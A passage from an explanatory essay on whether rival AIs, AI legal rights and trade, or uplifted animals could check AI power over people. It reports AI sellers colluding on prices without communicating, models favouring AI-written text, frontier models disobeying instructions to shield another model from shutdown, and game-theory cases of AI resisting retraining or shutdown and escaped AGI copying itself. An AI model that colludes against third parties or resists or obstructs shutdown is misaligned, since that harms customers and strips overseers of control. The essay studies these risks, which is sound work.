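| Two, one running on a larger model | 21% |

The third seller made the collusion worse by this measure, and only the fourth and fifth undermined it. The competitive price usually falls as sellers join, so customers facing three sellers did not necessarily pay more than those facing two, but they missed the benefit a third seller should have brought. Collusion between two sellers weakened when they had different goals or information, but not when they differed in ability. In that case, the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

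Prices can stay above the competitive level even with five AI sellers. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms chose how much to produce, and in three experiments average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive level. The four largest firms held back production. The smallest produced more than it would have in a competitive market and profited from the higher prices, but it was too small to bring them down to the competitive level. Agents may also get better at collusion with practice. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with prompts refined through experience colluded more steadily, including in markets they had not seen before.

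Garra partly reproduced the original result with DeepSeek-V3.1, then tested ways to lower prices, including adding a new seller. A warning in the prompt lowered prices somewhat, and charging the agents for the damage they were expected to cause brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a seller that behaved randomly had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with such a seller. This is the best direct evidence that a new agent can act as a check on existing ones, but the new seller succeeded because it was unpredictable, which would be a poor quality in an agent meant to guard against others.

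In all these experiments, the extra profit belongs to the firms' human owners, so this is still mostly some people competing with others through their software. But Wu's argument depends on rival AIs obstructing each other, and these rivals found a way to cooperate at the expense of third parties without communicating.

### Favouring and protecting other AI

People could also lose out if AI agents preferred to deal with other AI agents. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five language models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films. In each pair, a person had written one description and an AI the other. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the models chose it more often than human judges did:

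| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| 109 products | 89% | 36% |
| 100 scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| 250 films | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and the models are now old. For film descriptions written by GPT-3.5, models and people chose almost identically. Newer models still seem to have the bias toward AI-written text. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed matched pairs of papers, and the human-written paper won only 19% to 29% of the time. When human annotators judged the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead, they chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33% of the time.

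The models' preference for AI-written text does not appear to be loyalty to their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices that Laurito and colleagues had collected, and estimated the advantage of a model's own writing at only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models mostly preferred the same AI-written descriptions, whichever model had produced them.

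Models can be prejudiced against text labelled as AI-written. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 13 models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau alongside GPT-4's versions, and asked which better matched a given style. The models chose the AI version 49% of the time without labels, 30% with correct labels, and 64% with the labels swapped. Labelling the AI version as human instead of AI therefore raised its share by 34 points, compared with 14 points among 556 people.

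So AI systems can favor AI-written prose and still rate it lower when it is identified as such. The preference for AI prose does little harm to a human seller, because she can have an AI write her advertisement. She has to pay for this, and Laurito and colleagues call the cost a "gate tax". The bias would become a competitive risk if AI agents did most of the buying and selling and rarely chose people as partners. Adding another company's model would not correct the bias, since that model would probably share it.

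Evidence that AI systems protect each other is more worrying. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that eight leading models disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, at rates of up to 99%, although nobody had asked them to protect it. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models may be copying human habits of protecting others, that they may dislike harming other agents, or that this may be "something resembling AI solidarity". In each case, the behavior would make it harder for people to switch off a dangerous AI. The tests were staged, so they don't show how often AI systems would do this in ordinary work, but they are a reason to find out before asking one AI to guard another.

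### When a new AI system would act as a check

An added AI system is likely to protect people only if it has different goals from the AI it is meant to check, fails independently of it, has comparable power and has a reason to side with people.

Different goals make it harder for AI systems to reach an agreement at people's expense, as the pricing experiments with patient and impatient agents suggest. But different goals are not enough to prevent such an agreement, because two AIs that want different things can divide the world between them. For example, an AI that wants deserts for solar panels would have little reason to fight one that wants cold regions for data centres.

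A second AI monitor helps more if its failures are independent of the first's. Suppose one monitor misses 20 of every 100 dangerous actions. A second monitor with the same error rate, failing independently, would miss a fifth of those 20, so only four would escape both. If the two monitors shared a blind spot covering ten of the 100 actions but otherwise failed independently, about 11 would escape both, and adding more monitors with the same blind spot would never bring the number below ten. If the second monitor were an exact copy that made the same mistakes, all 20 would still escape.

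Diffusion of responsibility could make two monitors worse than one, because each may rely on the other to catch dangerous actions. If this led each monitor to miss half of them, a quarter would escape both, even if the monitors' mistakes were independent. The results of Srinivasan and colleagues suggest giving one monitor clear responsibility and the authority to act.

Comparable power matters because a monitor must be able to stop what it detects. It may be safer for a weak AI to go along with a strong one, as the smaller model did in experiments by Keppo and colleagues. A newcomer much stronger than the existing AI could easily stop it, but people would then need something to check the newcomer.

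A new AI might side with people because of its own values, if alignment has worked. It might also do so because people have something it needs, such as money or legal recognition, and contracts between people and AI might help in that case. Without any such reason, a new AI could weaken the existing one and then take its place.

| Added system | Different goals | Independent failures | Comparable power | Reason to side with people |
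|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the strongest model | Only through its instructions | No | Yes | The same as the original's, if any |
| A rival company's best model | Partly | Partly | Yes | Its training, and its customers' money |
| A small, specialised monitor | Yes | More likely | No | Its training |
| A separately trained AI working for a public auditor | Yes | More likely | Only with a large budget | Its training, and an owner who answers to the public |

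*Rough judgements, for illustration.*

Companies have good commercial reasons to build the systems in the top two rows and are already doing so. The auditor's AI comes closest to meeting all four conditions and has the best chance of reducing the risk from other AI by more than it adds. But a separately trained model of that strength would be expensive, and its main product would be reports of problems with other people's AI, so a government would probably have to pay for it.

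## Whether trade and legal rights would keep the competition peaceful

An AI has some reason to side with people if it gains from dealing with them. Since David Ricardo's work in the early nineteenth century, economists have known that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This is a good reason to expect some trade between people and AI, but a weaker reason to expect that people could live on what they earned or that AI would rather trade than steal.

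### Trading with a better worker

Suppose an AI and a person can each write reports and repair servers. With a day's use of its chips, the AI can write 60 reports or, by steering a robot, make 12 repairs. The person can write two reports or make four repairs in a day. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up five reports for every repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, meaning they give up less other work to make one.

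At first, the person and the AI each spend half the day on repairs and half on reports. Then they agree to trade at two reports per repair. The person now spends the whole day on repairs, making four and selling two to the AI. The AI needs to make only four repairs itself, which takes a third of its day, and it writes 40 reports in the remaining time.

| | AI's reports | AI's repairs | Person's reports | Person's repairs |
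|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 30 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| With trade | 36 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Both have as many repairs as before and more reports. Any price between half a report and five reports would leave both better off.

### Wages and the cost of living

The example assumes that the person survives. Suppose that the land that feeds one person could instead hold solar panels that power the AI. The AI makes 12 repairs a day and the person makes four, so the AI can pay more rent than the person unless its chips cost more than the value of eight repairs a day. If the AI outbid the person for the land, the person would still have a comparative advantage in repairs but could not afford food.

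Whether trade would keep the peace therefore depends a lot on which resource is scarce. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that people need energy but don't need AI chips. An AI that was short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers, keep the chips for more valuable work, and pay in things it could produce easily. An AI that was short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. At the end of 2026, chips and their memory seem to be scarcer than energy, which is better for people, but energy could become the scarcer resource as chip production grows.

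In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) concludes that if AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing, nobody would earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. If an AI could do an hour of bookkeeping for $5 of computing, a bookkeeper could not charge much more than $5 for that hour. Wages would stay above zero because computing power would still be scarce, but they would stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of total income would shrink towards zero.

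Restrepo also argues that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages never fall below their level before AGI (AI able to do all valuable work). If they did, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. But he notes that this argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because it would have to bid for them against the AI economy. Wages and income from land combined would still rise, though this would do little to help people who rent.

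Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett, models that case with a standard formula:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. If AI can replace any worker, adding AI is the same as adding labour. Suppose that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, and that c is 0.1. Wages then fall by about half, because they change by a factor of 1,000^(−0.1). Better technology would have to double the economy's productivity to make up for this.

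Barnett thinks technology may well keep ahead for many years, but he doubts it can do so forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In January 2025, he guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. The argument about physical limits does little to support the 20-year figure, which depends more on whether AI multiplies faster than factories and railways. Low wages also wouldn't have to mean poverty, since people could live on dividends, benefits or charity.

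### What happened to the horses

Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something when engines arrived, and most of them disappeared anyway. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect better for people:

- Engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, so horses had little to specialise in. An AI might replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists, which leaves more room for a division of labour.
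- People can use new technology and machines. A farmer can drive a tractor, but a horse can't.
- People own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make.

The first reason implies that people will produce more, but they may not earn more, because AI could make their products so abundant that prices collapse. Tabarrok accepts this. The second reason depends on how fast the tools improve. In a toy model from *Learning more from horse employment history*, people stay employed only if technology that helps workers advances fast enough relative to technology that replaces them. If workers' productivity grew 2% a year and their replacements' grew 10%, then after 30 years workers would be about 1.8 times as productive as they were at the start, and their replacements about 17 times.

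The third reason seems the strongest, but it holds only while people own the AIs. Even then, *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. The discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives the example that around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished, although they too have a comparative advantage in something.

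### Attack or trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, focus more on whether AI would attack people than on what it would pay them. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, plan strategically and have different goals from people. Under current law, such an AI is property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%, so it has good reason to retrain the AI or switch it off. The AI can foresee this, so it has good reason to resist.

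Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players, people and AI. "Attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, and for people it includes switching the AI off or changing its goals. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

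If people attack, AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AI either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A law against switching AIs off could keep AI from rebelling in the model, but the arrangement is fragile. The law could raise the payoff of an AI that obeys while people exploit it from zero to 1,500, leaving people with 3,500. AI would then obey, because 1,500 is better than the 1,000 from rebelling, and people would go on exploiting it, because 3,500 is better than 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. AI might also suspect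 that people would repeal the law once it became expensive.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A peace treaty would not work as a contract, because no court would be left to hear the case after a successful attack. Small deals are easier to enforce, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power. Without contracts, a buyer can gain by taking the goods and not paying, so the two sides don't trade and each gets a payoff of 1. With contracts, honest trade gives each side 3, while a side that cheats has to pay damages and gets only 2.

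A payoff of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001. The game then becomes:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With trade and legal rights, peace is the best outcome for both sides, but it isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If trade has a payoff of 5,001, a side should trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will too. At 6,000, it needs to be only more than 50% sure, and at 10,000 it should trade even if the other side is 80% likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI is dangerous, so that AI has some evidence of what people intend.

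They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. This supports the general idea, but both groups in each study were human, and neither could copy itself to do the other's work.

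### Whether the gains would last

In the repeated game, an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 whenever it attacks, even after thousands of profitable deals. But a real attacker would keep much of what it had already earned, so at any moment the 5,000 should be compared with the value of the trade still to come.

That value may be too small to prevent an attack. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each deal that trade will end, perhaps because AI has learned to do the work itself. The two sides can then expect about 1,000 more deals, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than the gain from attacking. Trade is worth more only if the chance of its ending stays below 0.06% per deal. If future gains are discounted heavily enough, no number of rounds is sufficient, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general just mean that more rounds were needed.

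In Restrepo's model, when the AI economy is much larger than the human one, the price of human work settles at what the same work would cost AI. In the example with the servers, a repair would sell for five reports, and the person would earn 20 reports a day. But the AI would gain nothing, because it could make the repairs itself at the same cost. In the model's long run, the owners of computing power earn the same whether people work or not. An AI that owned its chips would lose no income if people disappeared, and it could use their land.

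AI might still avoid a war because war destroys resources. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting and should accept any peaceful share above that. But if AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 5%, AI could expect about 90% from fighting and people about 5%. A peace that both sides preferred to war would then leave people with about 5% to 10% of the world's resources, which might not be enough to secure their future.

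Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that had no use for people and was powerful enough to win with almost no losses. They suggest ensuring that an AI would lose a lot by attacking. An off-switch would help even if it worked only some of the time. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since losing the chips would hurt AI more than it would hurt people. These measures don't depend on AI having rights, and they may do more for peace than trade does.

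### Copies that outbid everyone

Voluntary trade could still leave people with very little. Suppose AIs own 1% of all wealth and reinvest their earnings in chips and copies of themselves, so that their wealth grows by 20% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. They would own half of all wealth after about 30 years without breaking a contract. A farmer who sold land to an AI might be happy with the price, but the families who used to buy the farmer's food would have had no say in the sale.

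Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs a right to copy themselves, to improve their own abilities or to keep their activities private. But this restricts only the copying that AIs do on their own initiative. A company could still make millions of copies of a model it owned, and its shareholders would then outbid other people. Barring AIs from owning property would keep the wealth with humans, as Tabarrok's third reason requires, but it would also remove the trade that is supposed to keep the competition peaceful.

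### Who would enforce the contracts

A contract is useful only if someone can make both parties keep it. Human courts and police would do this at first. Legal rights would make enforcement easier in one respect, because a court can fine an AI that owns property. However, the courts might come to rely on AI, or the state might stop depending on its citizens, as in gradual disempowerment. People would then be relying on AI, the other party to the contract, to enforce it.

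AIs might want fair courts for their own reasons. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that they would benefit from a social contract that protected them from each other as well as from people. That may be true, but AIs could have a legal system that protected only AIs. *Against Coercion* would also give each AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and of the computing power it needs to exist, which is hard to combine with an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the general worry that rights and shutdown are incompatible. It argues that courts routinely balance conflicting human rights, so an AI could have rights and still be subject to shutdown after due process. But a court that took a week to decide would be too slow for an AI that could copy itself in minutes, so people would need the power to act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

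The game also treats people and AI as one player each, but one group of AIs, or one government, could start a conflict that benefited it and hurt its side as a whole. Salib and Goldstein quote a history of Portugal that describes a similar case. The Inquisition seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent and used those assets to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, and the country as a whole lost. But the Inquisition gained, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

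### Partners in nature

A more hopeful argument comes from biology, where strong animals often leave weaker ones alone or even help them. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating the young, apparently because rodents are easier to catch with the monkeys around. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. When jellyfish sting swimmers, people mostly swim somewhere else. If this is how powerful creatures usually treat others, a powerful AI might also cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Cooperation should even be easier, because people and AI can talk to each other, while people can't explain a job to an ant.

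Greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as violence, so it doesn't automatically make violence more attractive. But it also makes partners easier to replace. Salib and Goldstein mention cleaner fish, which swim safely into the mouths of larger fish to eat debris from their teeth. The larger fish can't clean their own teeth. If they could do so effortlessly, they would gain more by eating the cleaner fish than by sparing them.

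Counting peaceful relationships in nature is also misleading, because the species that lost are no longer there to count. Many rainforest species died out because people wanted the land, even though nobody was hostile to them. People would be harder to ignore than plankton, since they use land and electricity that AI could use and might try to switch AI off. Being useful to AI would not keep people in charge either. Honeybees and pet cats have benefited from people, but people decide where they live and how many of them there are. A similar position would be a permanent loss of control for humanity.

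AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) compares AGI to invasive species such as cane toads and zebra mussels. It defines AGI as autonomous systems that do most tasks as well as a human expert, and argues that a released AGI could earn money, rent servers, copy itself and hire people. It also argues that safety training would not restrain the AGI for long, because users can remove it. Removing it from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, cost about $200 in computing. People might be useful to such an AGI "at first", but it would improve itself and eventually replace them as the dominant beings on Earth.

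The AI Frontiers article calls this outcome "virtually inevitable" if AGI is widely released. That is too strong, because other AIs could resist an escaped one, and AGI that was only as good as human experts would face many of the obstacles that human criminals face. But the article does identify a case that contracts handle badly, since a court can't fine an AI that it can't find, or one that can abandon a bankrupt copy and start again under another name. Legal rights might persuade some escaped AIs to come forward, but they would be less likely to persuade AIs that had a lot to hide.

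### Adding another trading partner

A new kind of agent can raise or lower what people earn. Suppose newcomers arrive who can each make ten repairs or write ten reports in a day, so they give up one report for each repair they make. Once there are enough of them to do all the repairs the AI wants to buy, a repair trades for only about one report. A person who used to sell four repairs a day for eight reports now gets four. If the newcomers were instead good at writing reports and needed repairs, each repair would trade for more reports, and people would be better off.

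Newcomers could also raise or lower the incentive to attack. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI that destroys its human trading partners gives up 3 per deal. If it could get 2 of those 3 from a newcomer instead, it would give up only 1, and it would take about 5,000 further deals, rather than 1,667, for peace to be worth more than an attack. But if the AI earned 3 per deal from humans and another 3 from the newcomer, and the newcomer refused to trade with any AI that attacked people, an attacker would give up 6 for each pair of deals, and 834 deals with each partner would be enough.

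People should therefore prefer newcomers that buy what people sell and would also lose something if people were attacked. Enhanced humans would probably lose something in such an attack, though they would compete with other people for many of the same jobs. Another AI model that can do human work is less likely to meet either condition, because its owner can keep copying it until the price of that work falls to the cost of running the chips.

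## Animals made more intelligent

An uplifted dolphin might make a good trading partner, because it could work under water, where people are clumsy, and would need people for tasks that require hands. Brin (2014), in *Will we uplift other species to sapience?*, hopes for something similar. He imagines dolphins as partners and critics in looking after the oceans, and thinks the descendants of elephants might make perfect inhabitants of asteroid colonies. Gent saw uplifted animals as rivals instead. Both were thinking far ahead, since the most impressive animals researchers have produced so far include monkeys that are better than usual at remembering a coloured shape for half a minute.

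### The case for uplift and the objections

Brin notes that apes, parrots, crows, sea lions and elephants all show rudimentary language or tool use, and that they all seem to have stopped at about the same level, which he calls a glass ceiling. People somehow broke through it, and he thinks they therefore owe other animals help in doing the same. Uplift would change only a small group within each species, so ordinary dolphins could go on living as they do, while the uplifted ones contributed ideas and skills that people lack.

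The argument that good luck creates a duty is doubtful. People have a duty to help only if the animals would be better off, and Brin's evidence that they would be is his belief that dolphin parents would volunteer if they could picture their descendants. In *All Together Now*, Dvorsky (2006) instead suggests thinking of great apes as disabled humans, to whom society owes help and accommodation. But disabled people often struggle because others built the world around abilities they don't have. A wild chimpanzee lives in a forest that suits it, so the comparison works better for captive apes.

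Some critics object that uplift treats being like a human as the goal. Dvorsky replies that the aim is better functioning and health, and that most advocates of uplift want humans to outgrow their own limits too. But people would decide what counts as better functioning, probably with tests they find easy to score.

Another objection is that the animal would lose its former self. Dvorsky thinks an uplifted animal that kept its memories would look back on its old life much as an adult looks back on childhood. That may be right for an adult ape with a brain implant. The objection hardly applies to genetic uplift, which would start with embryos that have no former self to lose.

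The objection Brin finds most compelling is that the animals would suffer. He expects generations of "awkward fits and starts" and told Scientific American that the first attempts would probably go badly. He accepts this for the sake of the animals' descendants. In Gizmodo's *Should we upgrade the intelligence of animals*, the bioethicist James Hughes says that primates might benefit from this research, which is rarely true of animal experiments. But the early animals would bear most of the pain for benefits that would go mostly to later ones, and none of them could consent to it.

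### Human genes in mice

The best-known experiments involve FOXP2, a gene that people need for normal speech. The human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee version by two amino acids, and researchers gave the human version to mice. *FOXP2*, a review, describes almost 300 measurements of these mice, and the results suggested that the change mainly affected the brain. Some of their neurons had longer branches than those of ordinary mice, and they squeaked at different frequencies.

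*Humanized Foxp2 accelerates learning* (Schreiweis, Bornschein and colleagues, 2014) found that the mice also learned faster in some situations. In one test, described in the MIT McGovern Institute's *McGovern neuroscientists identify key role of language gene* (2014), a mouse had to feel the texture of a maze floor to know whether to turn left or right for food. A mouse has to remember the rule at first, but the turn later becomes a habit, and the altered mice formed this habit sooner. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs stresses in *Humanized FoxP2 and the timing of habits* (2014) that the effect appeared only in certain tasks.

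Habits probably matter for speech, since a fluent speaker doesn't plan each movement of the tongue. But these mice had no words or grammar, and Charles (2026) concludes in *A single gene called FOXP2 differs by just two amino acids* that the gene brought them no closer to talking.

Later work has focused on genes that enlarge or fold the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to the review *Unraveling Neurodevelopment*, mice with the human gene SERPINA3 grew a folded cortex, which mice normally lack, and learned and remembered better as adults. Better learning and memory are closer to a general gain in intelligence than forming habits faster is, though the comparison is still with ordinary mice.

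Many other results concern cells and are not direct evidence about behaviour. *A 310-Base-Pair Switch in Primate Brain Evolution* (2026) describes mouse embryos that received the human version of a gene called DACH1. About 15% of the new cells that researchers tracked became a type that helps build a large cortex, compared with 4% in ordinary embryos. In *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) tested two genes that only humans have, using mouse embryos and chimpanzee brain tissue grown in a dish. One gene increased the number of early stem cells, the other turned more of their offspring into cortex-building cells, and the two together had both effects.

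In September 2026, a team at Stanford University reported that it had engineered mice to grow almost no cortex and then transplanted human brain tissue into the space. Within three months, more than 90% of the cortical tissue was human (Starr, 2026, *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened*). The mice with transplants did better in a maze than mice with no cortex and no transplant (MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, 2026). The transplant therefore seems to have restored some of what the mice had lost, rather than making a normal mouse more intelligent. After six months, the human tissue still resembled the cortex of a human fetus about halfway through pregnancy. The team's leader, Sergiu Pașca, told Starr, "These are still mice." The team wants to use them to study human brain disorders, and the human tissue also responded to injury (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists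 replace mouse cortex with human brain tissue to study neurological disorders*).

### Human genes in monkeys

Monkeys are a better test because their brains are much more like human ones. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019) added copies of a human gene for brain development to rhesus monkeys (*Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny*). These monkeys' brains matured more slowly, as human brains do, and the volume of grey matter in the cortex peaked about 164 days later than in ordinary monkeys. The researchers also showed monkeys a coloured shape, hid it, and had them pick it out up to 32 seconds later. The altered monkeys chose correctly more often than ordinary ones and reacted faster.

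The monkeys' brains did not end up larger, and the researchers call the memory results preliminary. Remembering a shape for half a minute would help with planning, but it is much simpler than deciding today what to hunt next week. Of the eight first-generation monkeys, two died before birth and one died at 76 days old. The researchers also killed three second-generation monkeys as fetuses to study their brains.

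*Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment with SRGAP2C, a gene found only in humans. At three to four years old, the altered monkeys were slower than ordinary ones at picking food out of small holes. At seven to eight, they were faster and succeeded more often. When food was behind a clear screen, they were also less likely to grab straight at it instead of reaching around. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing tool-making, because it tests careful hand movements and some self-control. However, the monkeys made no tools, and only four of the altered ones lived long enough to take the later tests.

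Brin supposes that a few dozen genes made the crucial difference between people and their ancestors. In *After many a summer dies the swan*, an editorial on the first monkey experiment, Chung-I Wu (2019) asks how many gene replacements would turn a chimpanzee into something that could ride the subway without causing mass panic. Nobody knows the number. The work of Eşiyok and colleagues suggests that combinations of genes matter, and even 30 genes would form 435 pairs.

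Genes unique to humans may also be only a small part of what makes humans intelligent. According to *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution*, the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, the chimpanzee's about 8 billion and the macaque's 1.7 billion. Chimpanzees have no human-specific genes but nearly five times as many cortical neurons as macaques, so other genes must be able to enlarge a brain a great deal. More neurons alone would not be enough, because intelligence also depends on how close together neurons are and how fast signals travel between them, according to *Human-specific genetic hallmarks in neocortical development*.

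### Brain implants and bigger-brained fish

An implant can improve an animal's performance without changing its genes. *Facilitation and restoration of cognitive function in primate prefrontal cortex* (2012) reports a test on rhesus monkeys that had learned to pick out a picture they had seen earlier. The researchers recorded how neurons fired when a monkey chose correctly, and later used the implant to reproduce that pattern. Cocaine made the monkeys worse at the task. But with the implant on, they chose the right picture 10% more often than they had before taking the drug, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists manipulate brainwaves of cocaine addled monkeys to improve decision making*.

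The implant replayed patterns of brain activity from when the monkey performed best. That could help an animal perform near its best more often, but a monkey that has never used grammar has no pattern for grammar to replay. The team later improved memory storage too, though Discover's *Augmenting memory with a neuroprosthesis* expresses doubt that gains on such a repetitive task would help a monkey in the wild. Wake Forest Baptist's *Scientists Use Prosthetic Device to Restore and Improve Impaired Decision-Making Ability* (2012) explains that the researchers aimed to help people with brain injuries.

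Selective breeding has the advantage that breeders don't need to know which genes matter. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues bred some guppies for large brains and others for small ones, an experiment they discuss in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). By the fifth generation, the two groups differed by 15.4% in brain size relative to body length and by 11.9% in number of neurons, according to a later study, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. Large-brained females did better at a learning task, but the biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that their larger brains were the reason. In the later study, brain size did not predict how 96 females learned when the rewarded choice kept changing.

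The benefit is therefore uncertain, and any advantage is only relative to other fish. The drawbacks may matter more for competition. The large-brained guppies had smaller guts, stored less fat and produced fewer offspring, according to Policy Horizons Canada's *Uplift and the 'grey ceiling'*. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello warns against assuming that other species would have the same drawbacks. But if uplifted apes had fewer young, their population would grow even more slowly than that of ordinary apes.

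### How much of a rival they would be

Suppose that somebody solves all these problems and raises 100 uplifted chimpanzees, and that their number then grows by 5% a year. After a century there would be

100 × 1.05^100 ≈ 13,000

which is the population of a small town. The growth rate makes a large difference:

| Growth per year | After 50 years | After 100 years | Time to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
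| 2% | 270 | 720 | 465 years |
| 5% | 1,150 | 13,000 | 189 years |
| 10% | 11,700 | 1.4 million | 97 years |

*All figures are illustrations, starting from 100 founders.*

Annual growth of 5% is a generous estimate for a population of animals made more intelligent. Human populations have rarely managed 4% a year through births alone, and chimpanzee mothers usually wait about five years between infants. Surrogate mothers could speed up growth, but this would require a supply of surrogates, and Meng and colleagues needed 42 to get 11 pregnancies. By comparison, 100 AI agents would become 13,000 in a little over three years if their number grew at the current rate of the hardware for running them.

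A small population could still matter if its members were much cleverer than people, but there is no sign that uplift would achieve that. Their bodies would also limit uplifted animals. Dolphins have no hands and can't light a fire under water, so they could not make metal tools by themselves. Chimpanzees' hands are less precise than ours, and they can't produce the full range of human speech. They could probably use sign language or a keyboard, and software could turn their words into speech. This would let them take part in human society but make them depend on devices that people build and repair.

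They would depend on people in other ways. The first generation would have no uplifted parents to learn from, so people would have to teach them, treat their illnesses and probably help them reproduce. Some species would also have little time to learn. One commenter on Brin's article points out that a dog lives only about 12 years. A group this dependent on people could hardly take over, though it could go on strike or sue for better treatment.

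Even so, there could well be conflict if people refused to let intelligent apes leave the laboratory. In Supply Side Liberal's *The Moral Duty of Uplift (in David Brin's Sense)* (2020), a supporter of uplift admits to being "genuinely worried about conflict". But 13,000 angry apes would be a much greater danger to their neighbours than to humanity's control over its future.

### Soldiers and workers

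More intelligent animals would be more dangerous if a government armed them. Policy Horizons Canada, a government foresight group, lists surveillance, espionage and combat among their possible uses. Navies already train dolphins and sea lions to find mines, so modest improvements to working animals seem more likely than animal soldiers that can talk. The improved working animals would mostly add to the power of the state that owned them.

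An animal soldier with human-level intelligence would be a poor investment. It would take a decade or more to raise, it would need food and medical care, and it might refuse orders. A drone avoids most of these problems, and factories can make thousands. Employers would probably prefer robots to intelligent animals for the same reasons, especially if courts ruled that such animals were entitled to wages.

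A small, dependent group can seize power if it holds most of the weapons. The rulers of Egypt bought and trained the Mamluks as slave soldiers because these men had no local allies, but in 1250 the Mamluks took over the country. However, the Mamluks were the equals of the people they overthrew, and their masters, unlike modern states, had no drones. A state that wanted an army of uplifted apes would also have to start decades in advance and would struggle to keep a large colony secret. Brin nonetheless expects a ban to push experiments into hiding, so he wants them done in the open, with critics watching.

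### Why uplift may come after human enhancement

Uplift has further to go than human enhancement, which starts with people who can already talk, plan and make tools. Researchers also know much more about human genes, because they have DNA from very large numbers of people, often along with their years of schooling or test scores, and can look for variants associated with higher intelligence. Nobody has similar data for chimpanzees or dolphins. The human results don't transfer easily, because many of the variants lie in stretches of DNA with no close equivalent in other animals.

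Animal experiments are slow too. The most intelligent animals take years to mature and are expensive to keep, and the law protects some of them. Mice breed quickly but start out much less intelligent. Anyone who judged the SRGAP2C monkeys only at age four would have concluded that the gene made them clumsier. A breeder who waited eight years to assess each generation would get through about 12 generations in a century. Very capable AI might identify the right genes much sooner, but that AI would exist before the more intelligent animals did.

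Success with animals might speed up human enhancement. If someone produced a rat that understood prime numbers, investors would probably be more interested in what the method could do for children than in producing more such rats. This may be the most realistic way for uplift research to affect the risk of competition with humanity, and it could raise or lower that risk.

### Which view fits

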